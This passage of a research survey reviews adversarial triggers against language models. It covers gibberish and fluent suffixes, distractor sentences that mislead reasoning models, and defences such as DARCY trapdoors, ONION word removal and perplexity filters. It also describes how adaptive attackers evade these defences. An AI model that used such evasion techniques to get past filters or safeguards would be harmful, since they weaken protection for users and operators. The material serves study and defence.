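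The right weight is hard to know in advance. EPO, the method in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore keeps several prompts at once, each with its own $\lambda$, and returns a range from fluent but weak to garbled but strong. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a variant that keeps the most important tokens and uses LLaDA, the model that fills in text over several passes, to replace the others with more fluent ones. ADAPT, the method by Cardoso and colleagues, increases the penalty gradually so that the search can favor strength early on. It can also exempt text that is already fluent enough from the penalty.

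Penalizing perplexity favors predictable text, which does not always suit the attack's purpose. Arockiaraj and colleagues added a GPT-2 perplexity term and a filter for common grammatical patterns to the 2019 search, which then produced triggers including "irredeemably disgusting garbage". This phrase reads naturally but is as openly negative as "sucks lifeless lifeless".

### What fluency costs

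In theory, requiring a trigger to be readable can't make the best possible trigger stronger, because the best readable trigger is also available without that requirement. The loss in strength could still be small, since some readable triggers may be nearly as strong as the best gibberish.

In the film-review experiments on the same classifier, the readable triggers were weaker than the 2019 triggers, leaving accuracy 6 to 24 points higher at equal length. Adding words closed part of the gap. On negative reviews, eight readable words reduced accuracy to 8.6%, about as much as three words of gibberish did (9.1%). On positive reviews, the eight readable words reduced it to 27.0%, compared with 18.9% for the gibberish.

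Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is "no inherent tradeoff" between naturalness and success. Among the 256 candidate phrases for negative reviews, the correlation between GPT-2's loss and the classifier's accuracy was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Choosing fluent phrases from the pool therefore weakened the attack very little. When they chose the final phrase without using GPT-2, accuracy on negative reviews fell only from 8.6% to 7.7%, while the phrase's GPT-2 loss rose from 6.65 to 8.88, making its perplexity about nine times as high.

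But all 256 candidates came from the same generator, so the correlation covers only phrases that were already fairly readable. The comparison with the 2019 triggers covers a wider range of readability and shows a clear trade-off.

Three other works varied the weight of a fluency penalty and found that more fluent prompts did worse at their task:

- Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG with four weights on 50 mostly difficult internal features of Gemma 2, and higher weights led to weaker activation. They had wanted to test whether a penalty might help by keeping the search out of dead ends, and it did not.
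- *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) used four weights in a search for prompts that have the same effect on a model as a given original. The more readable prompts reproduced the original's effect less well, which the paper calls a "perhaps surprising trade-off".
- *Fluent dreaming for language models* traced the same exchange between fluency and the activation of internal features.

None of these searches looked for a universal trigger, so they are evidence for the direction of the effect in universal attacks but not for its size. The 2022 attacks on DialoGPT are closer to universal attacks, and adding a fluency term left their success rate about the same. However, the triggers' perplexity was still far above that of ordinary conversation, so the term removed only the most extreme gibberish.

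### Readable sentences that mislead reasoning models

Instead of searching over tokens, an attacker can have one language model write candidate sentences and try them on another. This needs no gradients and produces fluent text from the start. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used this approach against reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They looked for sentences that could follow any mathematics problem and make the model get it wrong.

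Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the search ran on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same developer as the main target, DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o added text before or after a problem, V3 answered, and a third model checked the answer. GPT-4o then revised the text, for up to 20 rounds. The search led V3 to a wrong answer on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved, and 114 of the altered problems also led R1 to a wrong answer.

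People then checked the altered problems and found that only 60% kept their original meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. From the cases that passed both checks, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that did not depend on a particular problem and tested them on 225 others. The table shows how many times more often each model made mistakes with a trigger than without one. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's answers.

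| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's summary, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. If the paper numbers its sentences in the same order throughout, its results do not support this claim, because the cat sentence had no effect on R1 and little on the smaller model.

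The threefold increase in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the second figure counts a problem if any of three sentences led to a mistake. A model that makes random mistakes on 1.5% of attempts will fail at least once in three attempts on 4.4% of problems, without any trigger. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same hard problems, so three ordinary attempts would probably produce fewer errors than these calculations predict. A fair test would also give the unaltered problem three attempts. The results for single sentences don't have this flaw, and the largest increase for R1 is from 1.5% to 3%, or between three and four more problems out of 225.

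Two of the sentences also contain information that a model could reasonably use. In one problem, a shop owner spends $25,000 to open a store, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and recovers the opening cost in ten months. The correct monthly revenue is $4,000, but with the advice about saving 20% added, the model answered $4,625, which would be right if the owner saved a fifth of the profit and used the rest to recover the opening cost. The question about 175 suggests an answer, and in a geometry problem R1 eventually gave 175 after failing to settle on a solution.

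The sentences also made answers longer, which costs more money and takes more time even if the answer is right. The table shows the share of answers that exceeded a given multiple of the original length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1 | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

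Reasoning models can give answers of quite different lengths to the same problem, so some of these increases would probably have occurred without a trigger. Rajeev and colleagues give no comparable figures for a second run without one.

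## Do models find meaning in nonsensical prompts?

Nonsensical prompts can control a model's output precisely, and part of their effect comes from ordinary words and word fragments that people can pick out. It is much less certain that models process such prompts as they process ordinary language. Even if a string of gibberish makes a model write a certain sentence, a person may not be able to guess the sentence from the string, and the model may not handle the string like an English request.

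### Confident answers to leftover words

A year before the trigger paper, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) produced nonsense by deleting words instead of searching for them. Its method, input reduction, estimates each word's contribution to the model's confidence in its prediction by taking the dot product of the word's embedding with the gradient. It repeatedly deletes the least important word until any further deletion would change the prediction, using beam search to look for the shortest possible remainder.

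In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla uses John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5.

Feng and colleagues then gave online workers either the original or the reduced texts of examples that the models had answered correctly. The third task in the table is answering questions about pictures.

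| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Questions about pictures | 76.1% | 40.6% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced texts lack the information to support any answer. This is too strong for SNLI. People who ignored the reduced hypothesis would average 33% accuracy across the three labels, whatever they guessed, but these workers averaged 47%, so the remaining words still gave them some information.

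The models also had no way to decline a senseless question. Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence, because ordinary training never requires a model to be unsure about inputs that make no sense. To test a remedy, they trained the models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced text and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the model finds all answers equally probable. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and people's F1 on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened texts brought no such gain.

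### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

Input reduction only preserves a prediction the model has already made. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested whether gibberish can make a chat model write any sentence they chose. They took 200 sentences from each of four sources and, for each one, ran GCG for 1,000 steps to find a 20-token prompt. An attempt succeeded if the model's reply contained the sentence word for word. The table shows the results for the three harmless sources. The fourth source consisted of harmful sentences, which were no harder to produce.

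| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News titles | Work emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Success depended heavily on the target's length. On Vicuna-7B, the search succeeded for 91% of targets of up to ten tokens but for fewer than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67% on a Llama-2 model. When the target was a string of random tokens, success fell below 3%.

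The prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two broke more than 90%. This test is strict, because a prompt counts as broken if its reply differs from the target by even one word.

On the Llama models, successful gibberish prompts made the target sentence more probable than the plain request "Repeat this sentence:" did. This doesn't show that the models understand gibberish better than English, because a chat model often begins with a phrase of its own before it repeats anything, which would lower the probability that the reply opens with the target. On Vicuna, the plain request worked better for all three harmless sources.

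Some of the prompts are partly legible. One that made Llama-2-7B write "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States" contains "wiki", "what Road in" and "Minnesota". A reader could guess that it concerns a road in Minnesota, but not which one. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and prompts with more target tokens were not significantly more successful. But many prompts for Wikipedia sentences contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which never appeared in the targets. These tokens probably work because the models learned what Wikipedia articles look like.

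Cherepanova and Zou also looked for structure in the order of the tokens. They report a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a token given the one before it, of 13.08 for the gibberish, 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for ordinary prompts. These values can't be conditional entropies if they come from the 800 prompts. An entropy of 13 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among about 8,000 equally likely next tokens, and the 800 prompts contain only 16,000 tokens. The figures look more like entropies of token pairs, in which case they show only that some pairs recur.

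### A readable prompt and its twin

A nonsensical prompt could also reproduce the whole range of answers that a readable prompt leads to, instead of one fixed sentence. *Prompts have evil twins* measures how closely a prompt $p$ matches an original $p^{*}$ by collecting answers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ that the model wrote after the original and computing

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\log P(d_i \mid p^{*}) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

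This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two prompts make every answer equally probable. The first term does not depend on $p$, so the search only has to find the prompt that makes the collected answers most probable. The researchers ran this search with GCG, using 100 answers from Vicuna-7B for each original prompt. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess the original prompt from the same answers.

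| Prompt | Text | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Describe the star formation process." | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | "What leads to the creation of new stars?" | 16.3 |
| Result of the search | "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" | 4.4 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer is about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original prompt. After GPT-4's guess, it is about 12 million times less probable. These factors are large because they accumulate over the whole answer. In a 100-token answer, each token is on average about 4% less probable after the gibberish and 15% less probable after the guess.

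The readable question probably does worse because the measure depends on the exact wording of the answers. A reply to "What leads to" tends to begin differently from a reply to "Describe", even if it contains the same facts. The gibberish is therefore closer to the original prompt in its effect on the model's output, but not necessarily in meaning. A person could tell the topic from "of stars" and might read "Produ" and "cation" as a broken "production", but would be unlikely to guess the instruction to describe a process.

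The readable fragments left in the prompts come partly from the search method, which worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess. It then beat that guess on 92 of 100 prompts, compared with only 54 when it started from arbitrary tokens.

The researchers also gave 100 of the Vicuna prompts that had started from GPT-4's guess to other models, and GPT-4 rated whether each reply answered the original request. Gemini Pro earned the top rating on 75 prompts, Vicuna-7B itself on 71, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Prompts that relied on a quirk of Vicuna's weights would be unlikely to work as well on Gemini Pro. But these prompts may have kept words from GPT-4's guess that a capable model could have used to piece together the request.

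### Which tokens matter

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a nonsensical prompt affect a model's output. They recorded how the language model Pythia-6.9B continued passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that led to exactly the same continuations. They analysed 208 of these prompts.

One passage ends with "an autoimmune reaction causing the body's immune cells to", and the model continued it with "attack the body's own tissues". The matching gibberish contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they", so the continuation still follows grammatically. Gibberish prompts typically fit their continuations in this way. Their last token could almost never be deleted or replaced without changing the continuation, and the pair it formed with the continuation's first token was about as common as token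 pairs in ordinary text, but most of the pairs inside the gibberish never occurred in the model's training data.

Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted every token they could without changing the continuation, which shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. The deleted tokens were probably there only because the search requires a fixed length. The researchers then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Some tokens, which they call fillers, had hundreds of substitutes that left the continuation unchanged and had no common meaning. The other tokens, called keywords, had few such substitutes, and these tended to be related, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

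Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. But such cases are rare. Replacing a keyword changed exactly one word of the continuation only about 3% of the time. In those cases, the new word in the continuation was closer in meaning to the new keyword than to the old one 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

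People could partly identify the important tokens. The four researchers labelled each token as important or not after seeing the continuation. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 working substitutes, against 15 for the rest. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% for four coin flips. Because they had already seen the output, this test doesn't measure whether people could do the harder task of predicting it from the gibberish.

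*Prompts have evil twins* reports that replacing single tokens with a marker for unknown text usually did more damage to the gibberish than to the readable originals. This is compatible with the idea of fillers. If 15 of 10,000 possible substitutes for a token work, the other 99.85% fail, so one fixed replacement will usually do harm.

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. They could delete 61% of the tokens from these passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. The shortened passages often read like telegrams or unconnected lists of words. Shuffling the words ruined both kinds of prompt. So a model also ignores many of the words in ordinary text and depends heavily on the last one, and the search may simply exploit that.

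This applies most directly to models that continue whatever text they receive. In a chat model, chat markers separate the last token of the gibberish from the reply, so that token can't connect to the output in the same way. For the study's one instruction-tuned model, a version of OLMo, only 27% of the nonsensical prompts had any tokens that could be removed.

### Different activity inside the model

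A model can reach the same answer from two prompts in different ways. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared handwritten prompts with AutoPrompt triggers on factual recall from the LAMA benchmark, using two OPT models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model answered correctly 46% of the time with the triggers and 29% with the handwritten prompts, although the triggers' perplexity was about 75 times as high.

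For each prompt, Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units were active in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units ranged from 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds, including soft prompts. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's kind from the activity in any layer.

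Handwritten prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.66 on the smaller model. Between handwritten prompts and triggers, the correlation was 0.01 on the smaller model and 0.13 on the larger one. A trigger and a handwritten prompt that produced the same answers therefore did not necessarily activate similar units.

The overlap could be low partly because the two kinds of prompt contain different words. The comparison does not include scrambled versions of the handwritten prompts, which would have helped separate the effect of unfamiliar words from that of missing grammar. Kervadec and colleagues also suggest that only handwritten prompts activate units that respond to ordinary language, while triggers activate units that respond to things like computer code. But only four units in each model met their criteria for being typical of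 triggers, and in the larger model those units also responded to many ordinary words.

Cherepanova and Zou found a similar separation in a chat model, Llama-2-7B. When they plotted the model's internal vectors for successful gibberish prompts, ordinary English prompts and random tokens, each type formed a distinct cluster.

### Accidents or real regularities

One interpretation of these results is that nonsensical prompts work by accident. Training shapes a model's responses to ordinary text but leaves its responses to other strings more or less arbitrary, so a long search will eventually find a string that happens to have a useful effect. Another interpretation is that the prompts use real regularities that people miss because they expect grammar, such as the association between "wiki" and encyclopaedia articles. A prompt can contain tokens of both kinds.

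Some experiments do little to separate the two readings. Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of the larger OPT model, and nearly all the resulting triggers scored 0%. The effect therefore comes from training, which is consistent with both readings. The failure with random target strings is probably a failure of the search, because a model can usually copy a short random string on request, so suitable prompts probably exist. It is therefore weak evidence for the regularities reading, which it would support if it showed that gibberish can only lead a model to text that is already likely under the model.

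Cherepanova and Zou took a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books and searched for nonsensical prompts that would make it write facts from them. They succeeded on 36% of the targets, compared with 66% for the original model, so the prompts seem to depend on what the model has learned about the subject.

Transfer between models is a better test, because separately trained models should share regularities of language but not accidents. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) partly relied on transfer to argue for regularities in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They started with a readable text, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A GCG-style search on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B then changed the string until both models could translate it back into the original. For example, "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5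 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms" became a string that mixes "collected", "starfish", "arms" and the three numbers with fragments of code and unrelated words.

They then asked ordinary questions about the garbled texts. One set of texts contained facts about invented things, so that models could not answer from memory, and the other contained 100 easy maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o.

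| Texts and models | Original text | Shuffled start | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths problems, two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths problems, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled start is the important comparison because it already contains the words of the original. The search added about 26 points to the accuracy of models it had never used, so its changes must carry information that those models can use too. An accident in the weights of Mistral and Vicuna, the two search models, would not produce that gain. On the maths problems, the five other models kept a larger share of their original accuracy than the search models did.

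It is less clear that people can't perceive these regularities, because the comparison has no human baseline. The search may have put some words back in order or added related ones, which would help a human reader too. When Duan and colleagues ran the search without the original words, the results were much worse. Their analysis of a Llama-3 model indicates that it identifies the original words, gives less weight to the rest, and infers how the original words fit together as it processes the question. This is closer to coping with noise than to knowing a hidden language.

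Duan and colleagues also used gibberish as training data. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced each with a garbled version while keeping the answers readable. The table shows how models trained on different versions of the instructions scored on ordinary questions.

| Model | Readable | Garbled | Empty | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
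| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

Training on garbled instructions worked almost as well as training on readable ones. For the two smaller models, this is weak evidence that they found meaning in the garbled text, because training with no instructions came within about four points of training with readable ones. Those models evidently learned most of what they needed from the answers. The largest model did 12 points better with garbled instructions than with empty ones, so it must have connected the garbled text with the answers.

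## What defences were built against triggers, and how did they hold up?

Defences catch most triggers when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, but far fewer when the attacker can search for triggers that evade it. DARCY, a detector for text classifiers, caught about 99% of ordinary triggers in its own tests but failed against an attacker who had a copy of the detector. Filters for improbable text catch nearly all gibberish, but they miss fluent attacks and flag some legitimate text.

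A trigger is easier to defend against than an alteration tailored to one input. Because the same string is reused across inputs, a defender can run the attacker's search and learn what to look for. A language model can also flag the string if it is gibberish.

Human readers are less useful for spotting triggers in long texts. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, found a three-word trigger that cut a fake-news detector's accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news when added to the end of articles. They asked 78 people to rate the readability of such articles from 1 to 10. For 500-word articles, the trigger lowered the average rating only from 7.4 to 7.0.

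### Trapdoors

DARCY exploits the gradient search's tendency to move toward the lowest loss. The defender creates points of low loss in advance and watches for texts that land on them.

1. Choose one or more words for each label, called trapdoors. A good trapdoor for "positive" moves the classifier's last internal vector away from the typical vector for negative reviews. Trapdoors for the same label should have similar embeddings, and trapdoors for different labels should have dissimilar ones.
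2. Put the trapdoors in front of some training texts that have a different label, and change the label to match the trapdoor. In the paper's example, "queen gambit" goes in front of negative reviews, which the defender then labels positive. Train the classifier on the original and altered texts together.
3. Train a second, small network to recognise texts with trapdoors from the classifier's last internal vector.

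The loss in step 2 is

$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{trap}}$$

where the two terms are the losses on the original and altered texts, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the altered ones. An attacker who later searches for a trigger that makes negative reviews look positive should arrive at "queen gambit" or something close to it. The second network is necessary because the search may find a neighbouring word instead of the trapdoor itself, and a simple comparison of strings would miss it.

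Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets: two of film reviews, one of subjective and factual sentences, and one of news topics. The table shows their results averaged over the four. The last column shows results against an attacker who suspects a trap and skips the 20 best candidates at each step of the search.

| Classifier | Trapdoors per label | Triggers caught | Ordinary texts flagged | Triggers caught, attacker skips best 20 |
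|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 1 | 99.7% | 3.2% | 55.6% |
| RNN | 5 | 98.8% | 2.5% | 91.2% |
| CNN | 1 | 97.4% | 0.9% | about 50% |
| CNN | 5 | 99.8% | 4.0% | 87.2% |
| BERT | 1 | 86.6% | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| BERT | 5 | 98.9% | 3.0% | 92.2% |

RNN and CNN stand for the recurrent and convolutional networks described earlier. Using five trapdoors instead of one makes little difference against an unsuspecting attacker, except on BERT, but a large difference against a suspicious attacker, who avoids the most obvious words. With one trapdoor on BERT and the Stanford film reviews, DARCY caught only 1.6% of the suspicious attacker's triggers and flagged ordinary reviews at the same rate.

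Le and colleagues report an average false-positive rate (the share of ordinary texts flagged) below 1%, but their table gives 2% to 3%. Even a 3% rate can be a burden if attacks are rare. If one text in 1,000 contains a trigger, a detector with a 3% rate flags about 30 ordinary texts for every attack it catches.

Trapdoors had little effect on how well the classifiers handled ordinary texts. Le and colleagues report that F1 on these texts rose by 0.34% on average. Their table instead shows a slight loss, assuming the figures beside one of the rival detectors are for the unprotected classifier, as they appear to be. With five trapdoors, F1 fell by 1.2 points on the CNN and barely changed on the other two classifiers. The largest loss was 4.3 points, on a CNN with one trapdoor.

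### Attackers who know about the trapdoors

Le and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that the classifier contained trapdoors but had no access to the detector. The attacker ran the search ten times, treated the results as likely trapdoors, trained a copy of the detector on them, and looked for triggers that the copy missed. Against this attack, DARCY caught almost nothing with one trapdoor per label, usually about 90% with more than five, and over 98% with ten or more.

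An attacker who also skipped the best candidates was harder to stop. Fifteen trapdoors per label were enough when the attacker skipped up to ten candidates, but Le and colleagues needed 30 trapdoors when the attacker skipped 30 of the 40 candidates in the search.

Detection fell sharply when the attacker had the second network itself and could add it to the search, no matter how many trapdoors the classifier contained. DARCY's protection therefore depends on keeping that network secret.

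An attacker without access to the classifier might train a copy on its outputs and search for triggers on the copy. DARCY's trapdoors carried over to the copy to some degree on three of the four datasets, so DARCY could still catch some of the resulting triggers. Le and colleagues tested this only on CNNs and caution that the result depends on how well the attacker copies the model.

In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) report triggers that DARCY often misses. They also re-ran DARCY on ordinary triggers, using the same datasets and types of classifier as the original tests. It caught 95% of these triggers on average, but it also flagged 16% of ordinary texts, five times the original rate with five trapdoors. The settings may differ, but this suggests that DARCY's low false-positive rate is harder to reproduce than its detection rate.

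### Training on triggers

In adversarial training, the defender adds triggers to training texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier learns to ignore them. This takes fewer searches than training against alterations tailored to each text. But an attacker with the retrained classifier's weights can search for new triggers.

One of the rival detectors in the DARCY paper runs the trigger search on the classifier several times and trains a network to recognise the triggers it finds. Against an unsuspecting attacker, it caught 94% of triggers on three datasets but only 57% on the Stanford film reviews. Le and colleagues attribute this to the many artefacts in those reviews, which create so many effective triggers that a few searches can't find them all. Adversarial training on a handful of triggers would probably miss some for the same reason. Peng and colleagues state that training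 with noise in the embeddings usually fails against universal triggers, and their own triggers cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained BERT classifier by at least 34%.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that adversarial training is hard to apply to chat models because finding one adversarial suffix can take hours, and training needs new ones at every step. They instead trained models to refuse harmful requests written by people. This lowered one model's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but it still complied 95% of the time when a suffix was added. The experiment shows that ordinary refusal training doesn't protect against optimised suffixes, but it didn't test training on the suffixes themselves.

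### Removing words that do not fit

A defender can also delete suspicious words before the classifier reads the text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built such a filter against backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a secret word, such as "cf", later produces a chosen label. The filter computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text under GPT-2 and the perplexity $p_i$ of the text without word $i$. The word's suspicion score is

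$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION scores each word by how much more probable the sentence becomes when that word is deleted, so "cf" gets a high score in "I really love cf this 3D movie". It removes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without hurting accuracy on ordinary texts.

Across five backdoor attacks, ONION lowered the success rate by up to 56 points on average and accuracy on ordinary texts by about one point. On film reviews, it removed about three quarters of the planted words, along with almost as many ordinary words. It also removed at least one word from 29% of untampered reviews. The BERT classifier labelled about 82% of those reviews correctly, compared with 90% of the reviews that lost nothing. The deletions may not explain the gap, because reviews with rare words may be harder to classify anyway.

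Xu and colleagues found triggers on public language models without using any classifier, then tested a simpler version of ONION against these triggers. This version removes any word whose deletion lowers the perplexity at all, so it needs no threshold. The table shows attack success rates on prompt-based classifiers for five-token triggers and for backdoor words.

| Attack | Hate speech, no filter | Hate speech, filter | Film reviews, no filter | Film reviews, filter |
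|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers found by search | 51.1% | 17.9% | 62.6% | 14.4% |
| Backdoor words | 99.6% | 87.9% | 99.9% | 79.7% |

The filtered triggers did less damage than random words did without a filter (29% and 33%). A defence designed for backdoors thus worked much better on universal triggers than on backdoors. This may be because a backdoor word works alone, so the attack succeeds if that word survives, while a five-token trigger may fail if it loses any of its tokens. The filter lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 points on hate speech and 2.5 on film reviews. The larger loss on hate speech may come from the slang and odd spelling in tweets.

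In both tests, the attacker knew nothing about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could use a phrase that reads naturally, as Song and colleagues did, which would be much harder for the filter to detect.

### Hiding the words behind a toxic reply

Mehrabi and colleagues built a defence for chatbots that works on fluent triggers because it checks the chatbot's replies instead of the probability of the user's message. A toxicity classifier checks each reply before the chatbot sends it. If the reply is toxic, one interpretation method finds the word in it that most influenced the classifier, and another finds the word in the user's message that contributed most to that word. The chatbot then answers again with that word of the message hidden, and the process repeats until the classifier accepts the reply.

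The defence removed every toxic reply, as judged by the same classifier it uses. Hiding one word was enough in every conversation for all but one type of attack, and in almost 90% of conversations for the remaining type. Changing the subject whenever a reply was toxic also removed all toxic replies, but raters found the new replies much less relevant. The defence did better than hiding the attacker's actual trigger words, because words the attacking model wrote after the trigger sometimes contributed more to the toxic reply.

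The perfect score is partly circular, since the defence repeats until its own classifier rates the output as non-toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues also applied one round of the defence to GPT-2 on 100,000 prompts known to produce toxic text. The number of toxic outputs fell by 81% according to that classifier, but by only 31% and 23% according to two others. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than the headline result.

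The automatic attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the defence. When the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, one round of the defence removed 70% of the toxic replies. Mehrabi and colleagues expect the defence to work less well when a sentence is toxic as a whole but contains no toxic word.

### Perplexity filters for chat models

GCG's gibberish suffixes revived interest in filters for improbable text. Jain and colleagues tested the simplest kind, which blocks a prompt if the average cross-entropy of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

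A long prompt can hide a short suffix from this filter. If 180 ordinary tokens have an average cross-entropy of 3 and a 20-token suffix averages 10, the whole prompt averages only 3.7. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and blocks it if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain request in AdvBench, the benchmark from the GCG paper. On five chat models, the plain filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with GCG suffixes, and the windowed filter caught all of them. But the plain filter blocked 6% of ordinary instructions from another collection, and the windowed filter blocked 9%, with a rate of 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for a filter that simply rejects prompts. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey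 of attacks on generative models, reports that Alon and Kamfonas also found a high false-positive rate in 2023 when they relied on perplexity alone.

Jain and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew the filter, could compute its gradients, and added a perplexity term to the GCG loss. With a small weight on the term, the prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffix worked no better than the bare request. The attacker did best by cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10, which raised the jailbreak rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

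They took this as a sign that searches over text were too weak to meet both goals, and warned that better searches could change the result. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), the perplexity filter separated ordinary GCG suffixes perfectly from natural prompts, but an attacker who optimised against it produced prompts with lower perplexity than natural ones. The models in that paper only had to avoid writing the word "purple", a rule that is probably easier to attack than a refusal to help with a crime.

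A filter can do less harm to honest users if it sends suspicious prompts to a second defence instead of rejecting them. Jain and colleagues tried paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the prompt and usually removes the suffix. This reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the rate without an attack. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15%, so it makes more sense for prompts that a filter has flagged. An attacker with the paraphraser's weights could get around this defence, because GCG found an input that made a Llama-2 paraphraser write a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

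Jain and colleagues argue that such full knowledge is rarely realistic. Someone who has a chat model's weights can remove its refusal training directly and doesn't need a suffix, while a company can keep its filter and paraphraser secret.

### Unusual honest text and fluent attacks

A text's perplexity is only loosely related to whether its author means harm. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. The typo "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045, but "This film is bad", which reverses the meaning, scores 237.

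Some harmless text is naturally improbable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false alarms. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, describes GPT-2's probability estimates as weaker and less stable outside English. A filter built on GPT-2 might therefore also treat users who write in other languages less fairly, though the paper didn't test filters against attacks.

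The Gemini paper studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish and poorly against one that writes readable text. The filter may need almost no extra computation, because a model already computes the probabilities it uses as it processes the prompt.

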